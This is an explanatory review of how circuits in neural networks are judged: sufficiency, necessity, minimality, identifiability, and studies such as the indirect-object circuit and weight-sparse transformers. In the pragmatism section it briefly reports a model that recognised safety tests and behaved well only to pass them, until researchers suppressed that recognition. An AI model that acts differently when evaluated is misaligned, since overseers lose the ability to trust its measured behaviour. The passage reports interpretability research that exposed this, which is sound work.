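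The guarantees are also narrow. For the digits, each pixel could change by at most 0.01, and the circuit's logit for the correct class could still differ from the network's by 2.0. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The number of extra neurons needed for certification also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. In a test where it only had to keep half of the network's margin between the top two classes, ordinary circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and met this requirement 73% of the time, while certified ones needed 12.0. Verifiers still work poorly on transformers, so this kind of proof is far from practical for the language models in the previous sections.

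Proofs can also help establish minimality. Hadad and colleagues show that requiring both certificates together makes the test monotonic if two conditions hold. The region for the replaced values must include the region for the inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region must also be possible. A single greedy pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. The second condition is hard to meet because there may be no single image that produces all the activations in a mixture.

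For cardinal minimality, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the network. With a monotonic test, every sufficient circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is a smallest sufficient circuit. They searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons in the digit network, on 50 images. There are 6,579 such groups, so one image can require thousands of proofs. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of any sufficient circuit, and some of the greedy circuits met that bound exactly, which proves they are as small as possible. But in the OR network, the only blocking set is {A,B}, so A alone and B alone are both smallest sufficient circuits.

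### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee about the search. Discovery methods choose a circuit using a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and changing a few examples can change the circuit. The paper's method runs an existing search many times, deleting each example with a fixed probability before every run. It certifies a component as "in" if nearly all the runs include it, and as "out" if nearly all leave it out. It abstains on the rest, which the final circuit omits.

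The guarantee covers every dataset within r insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

Here τ is the share of runs that must agree, and p is the probability of deleting each example. Suppose τ is 0.95 and p is 0.9. The formula gives r = 5. If someone changes five examples, a run deletes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the change then has no effect on that run. At most 41% of the runs can give a different result, so a component that was in 95% of them is still in at least 54%, and the edits can't reverse the decision. Since the method estimates these shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

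Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers (two ResNets and a vision transformer) and on GPT-2 small, including the indirect-object task. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, they were at least as accurate as ordinary circuits and had up to 80% fewer edges. For the class "African crocodile", the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and abstained on one that responds to birds. These results are good evidence that many parts of ordinary circuits reflect the choice of examples.

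The theorem covers only which components stay in or out of the circuit. It doesn't cover sufficiency, which Anani and colleagues measured by experiment, or show that the circuit is minimal at any grade. The method can also certify an arbitrary choice. In the OR network, a search that always tests B first removes B on every run, so the method would certify A as in and B as out. If the search broke the tie at random, each node would appear in about half the runs. The method would then abstain on both, and the remaining circuit would fail without either node.

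### Why size can't choose between equal routes

The OR network also provides the main objection to using minimality to pick one explanation. A and B both copy X and feed the same gate, so swapping them leaves the network unchanged but turns {A} into {B}. Any rule for choosing circuits that depends only on the network's wiring, weights and responses to interventions must therefore select {B} if it selects {A}. A rule that returns only one of them must depend on something else, such as the order of pruning or a random seed, which isn't a fact about how the network computes.

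A stricter grade of minimality doesn't help us choose between {A} and {B}, because both are already cardinally minimal. Counting edges or adding up weights doesn't help either, because those totals are also equal.

Trained networks rarely contain exact copies of a route, so one route will usually be slightly smaller than another. But the difference between 40 edges and 41 is hardly evidence that the network relied on the smaller route. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that minimality helps when the data are too limited to choose among many explanations, but that researchers need more targeted interventions when several pathways are each enough to cause the output.

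Defenders of minimality can reply that they meant it to remove idle parts, such as v₆ in the toy network, not to select among routes. It removes them whether one circuit survives or several. On this reading, {A} and {B} are both acceptable explanations, and it is a mistake to call either one "the" circuit.

This is a reasonable retreat, but pruning can also remove active parts. B is active whenever X is 1, and it is pruned only because A is sufficient without it. As a result, {A,B} meets none of the four grades, not even quasi-minimality, although it was the only circuit that matched the OR network under every interchange intervention. The XOR network has a similar problem. Someone who accepts {v₁} as the explanation would expect disabling v₂ to change nothing, but it flips the output whenever x₁ is 1.

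A result from Simas suggests a better way to remove idle parts. If a system can receive every combination of its inputs' values, it has exactly one minimal sufficient set, which contains every input that can change the response. There can be more than one minimal set only if some combinations never occur. In Simas's smallest example, two inputs are always equal, so either is enough to determine the response. The same is true of A and B, the inputs to the OR gate. If we also require the right answer when one is 1 and the other is 0, the only minimal set is {A,B}, and a third node stuck at 0 would still be excluded.

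This version of minimality removes the idle node without choosing between the routes, but it takes more work to check. The mixed cases never occur when the OR network runs normally, so an experimenter has to force them. Simas also proves that checking whether even one input is removable can be coNP-complete, as hard as checking a sufficient reason for an MLP.

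## The view that a circuit must be necessary as well as sufficient

In the OR network, minimality prunes B from the circuit even though B is active. A sufficiency score doesn't detect this omission, but removing A from the network does, because B still produces the output.

The same reasoning applies to any network. If removing a circuit leaves the output unchanged, something in the rest of the network must be producing it, so the circuit can't be the whole explanation of the behaviour, however well it works alone. Anyone who plans to switch off a behaviour by disabling its circuit also needs the circuit to be necessary, and a faithfulness score of 1.0 doesn't guarantee that.

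On this view, a circuit should be both necessary and sufficient. Necessity alone isn't enough, because a necessary part can be too small to explain the model's behavior. When Wang and colleagues ablated the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, the logit difference on the indirect-object task changed sign. The block is therefore necessary, but it explains little about how the model picks a name.

### Removing one part or all of them

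The simplest necessity test is to ablate one component at a time and check whether performance drops. The necessity score from the first section is computed by ablating the whole circuit at once. The two methods give different results for {A,B} in the OR network, where performance drops only if both components are removed.

ERASER's comprehensiveness score tests necessity for text by measuring how much confidence the model loses when the whole rationale is removed. DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale faithful if it contains the inputs the model relied on most, and they take a low comprehensiveness score as a sign that the rationale had little influence. If a review contains two damning sentences, either one alone would score low because the model could still rely on the other. Marking both avoids this, and for some datasets DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the supporting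 evidence in at least part of the test set.

Another removal measure for text is the fraction of important words one must delete before the model's decision changes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that explanations that score best on this measure can score worst on sufficiency. Necessity and sufficiency can therefore favour different explanations, so necessity is not just a stricter form of sufficiency.

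### The completeness test in the IOI study

Wang and colleagues wanted a test that would reject {A} in an OR network and accept {A,B}. Theirs removes the same components from the circuit and from the full network, then compares what is left:

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A circuit is complete if removing any subset of its parts from both the circuit and the full network leaves the two with similar average logit differences. For example, if the network contains A and B but the circuit contains only A, removing A leaves the circuit empty, so it outputs 0. The network still has B and outputs X, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit containing both A and B is complete because it matches the network whichever parts we remove.

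They tried the test on a naive circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each of the induction, duplicate token and previous token types. This circuit does better on sufficiency than the full circuit of 26 heads. But when the three name movers are removed from both the naive circuit and the network, the naive circuit has no head left to copy the name, while the network's backup heads keep 95% of the logit difference. Removing random sets of heads also showed that the naive circuit was incomplete.

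The full circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. Wang and colleagues then searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time, choosing from a random sample at each step. The search found incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference. The match with the circuit's 87% faithfulness figure is a coincidence. The naive circuit had similarly large scores, so both circuits failed the hardest version of the test. The sets of heads found by the search had no obvious interpretation. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

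The same study's definition of minimality suits this view. A head belongs in the circuit if removing it matters once some set of other heads has been removed. In the OR network, A matters once B is off, so {A,B} counts as minimal, although it meets none of the four grades in the previous section. All 26 heads passed, some narrowly. With all the other name-moving heads off, removing one of the backups lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

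Later papers often use "completeness" for something simpler. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* measures it by removing the whole circuit and checking how badly the rest of the network performs, on the grounds that a small sample of subsets may give an unreliable estimate. This is the original test with K set to the entire circuit, so it can miss omissions that other choices of K would reveal. Suppose P, Q and R each copy X, and the output is P AND (Q OR R). The circuit {P,Q} works alone, and removing it breaks the output because P is gone. It therefore gets perfect scores on both sufficiency and whole-circuit removal, even though it leaves out R. The original test detects the omission when K is {Q}, because the circuit fails without Q but the network still works through R.

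The naive IOI circuit may be a similar case. If the backup name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, as the regular name movers do, then removing the naive circuit would also disable the backups, and the necessity test wouldn't reveal that the circuit leaves them out.

### What each direction of patching finds

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* analyses circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. The researchers built each gate in a toy transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1, except that the second outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. If s is the sum of the two outputs and ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the gates are:

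- AND: ReLU(s − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − s)
- ADDER: ReLU(s)

Noising starts with both heads on and turns one off. Denoising starts with both off and turns one on.

| Gate | Both on | One on | Both off | Change from noising one head | Change from denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

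Noising therefore finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Both methods find the inputs of an ADDER gate.

Most automated searches use noising, and how much of an OR gate they recover depends on the method. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate the effect of each edge with all the others left on, so it finds neither input. ACDC prunes greedily, so it keeps exactly one input, and the search order determines which. EdgePruning learns which edges to keep and also ends up with one input, but which one depends on the starting values.

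Circuits chosen for the two goals also omit different parts. Suppose the output is (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄), so the intact network outputs 2. The smallest circuits that produce 2 by themselves contain A₁, A₂ and one of the OR inputs. If we remove such a circuit, the other OR input still contributes 1. The smallest circuits whose removal brings the output to 0 contain A₃, A₄ and one of the AND inputs, but these produce only 1 by themselves. Only the circuit with all four parts passes both tests. This is probably the best argument for requiring both, although the example with P, Q and R shows that it can fail when one gate feeds another.

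### The cost of joint removal

Removing the inputs of an OR gate one at a time can fail to show that they matter, because the remaining input keeps the output at 1. The MLP blocks in GPT-2 small may behave similarly. Wang and colleagues could remove any one block after the first and still get good performance on the indirect-object task, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

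The difficulty is knowing which components to remove together. If three components can each do the job, removing any two still has no effect. The number of combinations grows quickly:

| Components | Single removals | Pairs | Triples | All non-empty subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (the IOI circuit's heads) | 26 | 325 | 2,600 | about 67 million |
| 144 (all heads in GPT-2 small) | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

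Each extra component doubles the number of subsets to test, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Removing the whole circuit takes one experiment, but the researcher must already have a candidate circuit.

Denoising can find OR inputs with less computation, since restoring either one has an effect by itself. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* therefore combines noising and denoising. For each edge, its version of ACDC adds the effect of corrupting the edge in a clean run to the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run, and keeps the edge if the total is large enough. Its version of EAP adds gradient estimates of the two effects, and its version of EdgePruning averages two separately learned sets of choices about which edges to keep.

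The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: indirect objects, comparing years, and grammatical agreement. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For each method, the researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits differed. This table gives the reduction in the average count on the indirect-object task:

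| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

At 5,000 edges, the reduction is about 10% of the circuit's size for EdgePruning and about 2.5% for ACDC. EAP gained least, which makes sense because EAP with noising alone finds no OR inputs and so doesn't choose arbitrarily between them. The results suggest that OR gates cause some of the disagreement between runs.

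Comparing the two directions also lets the researchers label edges. An edge that only noising finds is an AND edge, one that only denoising finds is an OR edge, and one that both find is an ADDER edge. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of edges. In the indirect-object circuit, the AND edges into a head mostly came from heads with different jobs. A name mover, for example, needed input from both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR edges mostly came from heads with the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, as we would expect if OR edges are spare routes.

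However, the combined circuits worked no better alone than the noising circuits from ACDC and EdgePruning, so someone who only wants a high faithfulness score has little reason to use the method. The paper acknowledges that this result makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are superior, and describes its contribution as largely theoretical.

### Which published circuits passed both tests

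In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues checked six circuits from the literature against formal statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Their three strictest tests were:

- **Equivalence:** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The circuit could win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
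- **Minimality:** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

Two of the circuits came from transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from code, so the researchers knew the correct circuits in advance. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models. These were the indirect-object circuit; the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern; the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation; and the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

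| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues tested four circuits from trained models, and none passed both equivalence and independence, the strict forms of sufficiency and necessity. The induction and docstring circuits, which did best, came from toy transformers. The researchers could remove about 50% of the edges from the greater-than circuit and 20% from the indirect-object circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

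These tests are hard to pass. A circuit that always scores below the full model fails equivalence, however small the gap. A circuit can fail independence even if the network is nearly useless without it, as long as the scores of the remaining network still rise and fall with the full model's. But passing equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it means only that the data don't show a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real violation.

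The same circuits did much better on milder tests. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's size. For all four tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this still held for every circuit except the docstring circuit.

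Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality. When they replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt, ablating the entire model did less damage on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks than ablating only the circuit. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros.

### Models trained to have separable circuits

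Researchers have also tried training networks so that small circuits can pass both tests. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models that OpenAI researchers trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few channels, which made training less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

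The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance when everything else was replaced with its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers instead ablated only the circuit's few nodes, performance fell severely.

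The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Only 41 edges connect the main components to the rest of the network, so there are few other routes to check.

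Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence that the unpruned model relies on the average than either ablation score is, because the prediction was about the unpruned model itself.

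Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the OpenAI researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives another reason to study them, finding that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

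Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits but doubted that pruning recovers what the model does. The main evidence comes from a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, so it can evidently assemble a circuit for a behaviour that the model never learned. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

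Drori also pruned a model 100 times on a task where it had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The training examples always paired a man with a woman. Of the 77 runs that performed well enough, many produced circuits that were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. These circuits probably chose the pronoun that didn't match the second name.

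This criticism applies most directly to circuits chosen for sufficiency. Drori mainly used zero ablation, and suggests that mean ablation might have given larger but more faithful circuits. However, it is hard to distinguish by removal between nodes that do the task and nodes that keep the network running. When Drori ranked nodes by how much damage removing each one caused, the circuits contained few of the top 20, but many of the missing nodes had no clear meaning and may only have kept the network's activations in their normal range.

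### Two working routes

Defenders of sufficiency reply that a strict necessity test rejects both {A} and {B} in the OR network, where each has a necessity score of 0, even though both nodes are active and each is enough to produce the output. Suppose a network has only A, which is both necessary and sufficient, and an engineer adds B as a copy. A's input, computation and output stay the same, but its necessity score drops from 1 to 0. Because the change comes from outside A, they argue, the score can't measure whether A's computation is a genuine way of producing the output.

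The problem extends beyond toy networks to language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that many edges in a language model can be individually dispensable because the computation can take redundant or compensating routes, as when backup heads take over.

Supporters of necessity can answer that the test should apply to {A,B} as a whole, which passes it. This is a good answer if the goal is to account for everything that can produce the output. But it requires giving up ordinary minimality, because {A,B} is still sufficient without B. No circuit in the OR network is sufficient, necessary and minimal in that sense. Supporters would have to ask for the smallest circuit that is both sufficient and necessary, or use Wang and colleagues' version of minimality.

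In an AND gate, {A,B} is also sufficient and necessary, so someone who knows only the sufficiency and necessity scores can't tell whether the network needs both parts or just one. To show that there are two routes, the researcher has to report that A and B each work alone, and the necessity test rejected both of those circuits.

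## The view that all sufficient circuits should be reported together

A full list of sufficient circuits distinguishes an OR gate from an AND gate, because {A}, {B} and {A,B} are each sufficient for the OR gate but only {A,B} is sufficient for the AND gate. On this view, a researcher who finds several sufficient circuits should therefore report all of them.

A complete list also shows which removals would break the behaviour, since removing components breaks it exactly when the remaining circuit isn't on the list. For the network P AND (Q OR R) from the previous section, the list is {P,Q}, {P,R} and {P,Q,R}. P is in all three, so the network can't work without it, but Q and R can replace each other. The scores for {P,Q} alone didn't show that R could replace Q.

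Current methods are not designed to produce such lists. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual search averages each edge's importance over all examples and returns one circuit, even if the network handles some examples differently. Chen and colleagues note that some benchmarks grade a search by how closely its circuit matches a single correct one. If the answer key for the OR network were {A}, a search that returned {B} would get no credit.

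### Identifiability

The argument for reporting the whole set borrows the concept of identifiability from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if the kind of data available could determine it. If we can observe only the sum of two numbers, and the sum is 10, the numbers could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and we can't find out which by measuring the sum again. We need a different measurement, such as their difference.

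*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept to explanations of neural networks. Explanations are identifiable under a fixed standard of validity if only one of them meets it. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. The same algorithm in two different places counts as two computations, so {A} and {B} are incompatible even though both copy X. An account of single neurons and an account of whole layers may both be right, because they simplify the network in different ways.

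Whether to count {A} and {B} as different answers depends partly on what the explanation is for. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are. Someone who only wants to know what algorithm a network runs might reasonably treat {A} and {B} as one answer, "a node copies the input", but someone who plans to edit node A has to distinguish them.

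### Questions, candidates and errors

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, an explanation is a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions about the network. The researcher declares three things in advance:

- the questions, with a weight for each
- the candidate explanations, such as all the subgraphs of the network
- a measure of the error between a candidate's answer and the network's.

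Each candidate e then has an average error:

L(e) = weighted average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

An explanation task is identifiable if exactly one candidate explanation has the lowest average error, ignoring differences the researcher has declared unimportant. If several candidates tie, the researcher should report all of them. If even the best candidate has a large error, the researcher needs a different class of candidates, and listing more from the same class won't help.

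The faithfulness score is a special case in which the only question is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs. The candidates are circuits, and each circuit's answer is its output when the rest of the network is ablated. In the OR network, {A}, {B} and {A,B} all have an error of 0. The paper recommends reporting that "either pathway suffices; both are consistent with the data".

### Two more questions for the OR network

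Suppose we also ask what the network outputs if we set A to 1, and what it outputs if we set B to 1. If a circuit contains the node, we set the node in the circuit and take the circuit's output as the answer. If the circuit doesn't contain the node, the intervention has no effect, because the node is already off.

| Question | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A,B} | Empty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
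| What is the output? | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| What if we set A to 1? | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |
| What if we set B to 1? | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average error | | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 5/6 |

The averages assume that the three questions have equal weight and that X is 1 in half of the cases. The circuit {B} gets the second question wrong when X is 0, so its error is 1/2 on one question out of three, or 1/6 overall. The circuit {A} makes the same mistake on the third question. Only {A,B} is always right, so the two extra questions make the task identifiable. This holds for any weights above zero, as long as X is sometimes 0.

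These are interchange interventions, since 1 is the value that A or B would take on the other input. Researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of such questions that an explanation answers correctly. In this framework, it equals one minus the average error. The removal tests in the previous section are also extra questions, such as what the network outputs if we set A to 0.

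### Why more questions can't add rivals

Adding a question can shrink the set of circuits that answer every question exactly or leave it unchanged, because a circuit that had already failed still fails and one that had passed may now fail. A researcher can't break a tie between passing circuits by dropping questions, because they would all still pass.

A researcher can break a tie by excluding candidates. If the researcher never considers circuits that contain B, {A} is selected. *The Dead Salmons* allows such restrictions but asks researchers to declare them, so that readers can treat them as assumptions, not findings.

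The guarantee is weaker for trained networks, where usually no small circuit answers every question exactly. Suppose there is only one question, and one circuit has an error of 0.1 on it while another has 0.2, so the first is the best. If we add an equally weighted question on which their errors are reversed, both circuits average 0.15 and tie. Setting a separate error limit for each question would restore the guarantee, because each new question would again add a condition that circuits must meet.

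### Lists for real models

*The Dead Salmons* acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the routes in a large network. Asking a wide range of questions also requires more runs to estimate the errors accurately. Even interchange interventions may not be enough, since Méloux and colleagues found small networks in which incompatible explanations all scored perfectly on them. Researchers should probably expect to end up with a set of circuits more often than with one.

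*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how all the sufficient circuits within a small group of neurons can be reported together. One test used a two-step question about *The Lion King*, with Simba as the intermediate step and "Scar" as the answer. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", which made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

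In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, four neurons were enough to change an answer. Yavuz had the model generate an answer with each of four subsets of that size, and it produced "Simba" every time. All four subsets contained the same two neurons, which a report of only one subset would not have shown. For some other questions, subsets with no neurons in common each changed the model's preference. These subsets only had to change an answer while the rest of the network ran, which is an easier test than working without it. The list of subsets is complete only for the 12 neurons that Yavuz had selected.

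A shorter report could give only what the circuits have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They studied a task in which Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits found with rare tokens had different edges from those found with common ones, but in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that structural differences between circuits are not enough to show that their mechanisms differ.

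Reporting the shared circuit works only if the alternative circuits overlap. If a search of the OR network returns {A} half the time and {B} the other half, neither node appears in most runs, so the shared circuit is empty. Listing both circuits would still be informative.

### Realism

Realists hold that a trained network implements a particular algorithm and that researchers should look for it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the ideal description of the network's internal computation its "ur-explanation" and argues that it is unique. The paper's standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs.

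By that standard, {A} fails even without an intervention. When {A} runs alone, B is 0, but in the intact network B is 1 whenever X is 1. The circuit {B} fails in the same way. A realist would therefore accept {A,B} as the report for the OR network, with a note that both nodes copy the input and either can turn the output on. To a realist, an investigation that ended with a list of three circuits would seem unfinished.

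Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend realism by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least approximately true. They first argue that networks predict new data so well that their internal representations probably correspond to real features of the world. They then argue that an explanation of a network is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the activations at every layer and those activations behave as representations when researchers intervene on them.

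This argument works only if an explanation is unlikely to succeed by accident. {A} and {B} show that matching the outputs is too weak a test. Causal tests can also give the wrong result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an activation represents something only if removing that information harms the network's performance, but removing it from A alone does no harm because B still has it. The realist would have to test A and B together, which brings back the problem of knowing which components to group.

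*The Dead Salmons* replies that realists need identifiability more than anyone, since they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. This seems right, though such evidence may not always exist. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions. The comparison may be too pessimistic for neural networks, because an experimenter can set any activation to any value, and for the OR network that was enough to identify the true algorithm.

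### Pragmatism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on what someone wants to do with it. Pragmatists go further and judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that whether an explanation is unique may not matter for these purposes.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes giving up the goal of complete reverse-engineering in favour of work it can measure on practical tasks. One of its examples is a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model was recognising the tests and behaving well to pass them. Without needing a complete circuit, researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about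 8%.

The team also regrets spending much of 2024 on reducing the error in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of activations, because it was unclear what a given error meant for any practical use. A pragmatist could object to a faithfulness score of 0.87 for the same reason.

For the OR network, a pragmatist would accept different reports depending on their purpose. Either {A} or {B} is enough to predict the output on ordinary inputs. One circuit is also enough for an engineer who wants to force the output to 1, because setting either node to 1 does this. But to force the output to 0, the engineer has to disable both nodes, so the report needs to name both.

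This is close to the view that *The Dead Salmons* calls pragmatic. Each job corresponds to a choice of questions, and once the questions are chosen, it is a matter of fact which explanation does best on them. The disagreement is about when to stop looking for circuits. A pragmatist can stop at the first circuit that does the job. The full list is more useful if the purpose might change, because someone who later needs a circuit for a different job will know that there are others.

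### Explanatory virtues

Another approach is to choose the explanation with the most "explanatory virtues", which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want such criteria partly because two research groups had published mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model. They consider three virtues the most important for choosing between explanations:

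- **Simplicity** can mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program.
- **Fruitfulness** is how well the explanation predicts data that weren't available when someone proposed it.
- **Hard-to-varyness** means that no small change to the explanation would increase the value of log(accuracy) − complexity, where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data.

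On ordinary inputs, simplicity favours {A} and {B} over {A,B} but gives no reason to choose between them, since they are the same size. Hard-to-varyness gives the same result, because dropping B from {A,B} reduces complexity without reducing accuracy, while {A} and {B} are equally hard to vary. All three circuits are equally fruitful if the new data are more ordinary inputs, but only {A,B} predicts the results of the interventions. Someone who chooses by these virtues would therefore accept "one copying node is enough" before the interventions and {A,B} afterwards.

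Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value unification, which is how well an explanation connects many observations. They rate circuit explanations poorly on it because researchers usually study each circuit separately. Unification could decide between A and B if, for example, A also took part in another behaviour, but that would hardly be evidence that the network relied on A more than B for the behaviour being explained.

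*The Dead Salmons* treats virtues as restrictions on the candidates or as prior probabilities. Suppose someone considers {A} and {B} each twice as likely as {A,B} because they are simpler. The probabilities are then 40%, 40% and 20%, and ordinary inputs don't change them. The experimenter then sets A to 1 while X is 0 and gets an output of 1. This rules out {B} and leaves {A} at 67% and {A,B} at 33%. Setting B to 1 in the same way also gives 1, which rules out {A} and raises {A,B} to 100%. In a large network where nobody has found the right interventions, the probabilities would stay spread over several circuits and would still depend on the preference for simplicity.

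## How the sufficiency score depends on what replaces the rest of the network

The list of sufficient circuits for the OR network depends on ablating a node by setting it to 0. The table shows what circuit {A} outputs if the experimenter overwrites B in other ways, both in the OR network and in the AND network, which has an AND gate in place of the OR gate. The row that replaces B with its mean uses the ReLU versions of the gates, and the mean is 0.5 if X is 0 and 1 equally often.

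| Value given to B | Output of {A} in the OR network | Output of {A} in the AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | X | always 0 |
| Its mean, 0.5 | 1 if X is 1, 0.5 if X is 0 | 0.5 if X is 1, 0 if X is 0 |
| Its value on the other input | always 1 | always 0 |
| The constant that works best | X (with B at 0) | X (with B at 1) |

Even for two nodes, "the circuit alone" can refer to different tests, depending on what replaces the rest of the network. If the replacement values are zeros, {A} is sufficient in the OR network but not in the AND network. If they come from the other input, {A} is sufficient in neither, and {A,B} is the only circuit left on the OR network's list. If they are the best constant, {A} is sufficient in both, so the list no longer distinguishes an OR gate from an AND gate.

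Experiments on real networks require more choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six that define an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, the kind of part to ablate and the token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

### What each replacement value lets through

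Mean and resample ablation preserve signals that are the same for every input, while zero ablation erases them. Miller and colleagues show the difference in a tiny transformer compiled from code, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every string. The circuit therefore still works if that connection is resample-ablated, but not if it is zero-ablated.

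Earlier researchers had graded three automated searches on this network against the circuit needed under zero ablation. The searches used resample ablation, so all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the searches to work on connections and graded all three against the circuit needed under resample ablation, which all three recovered perfectly.

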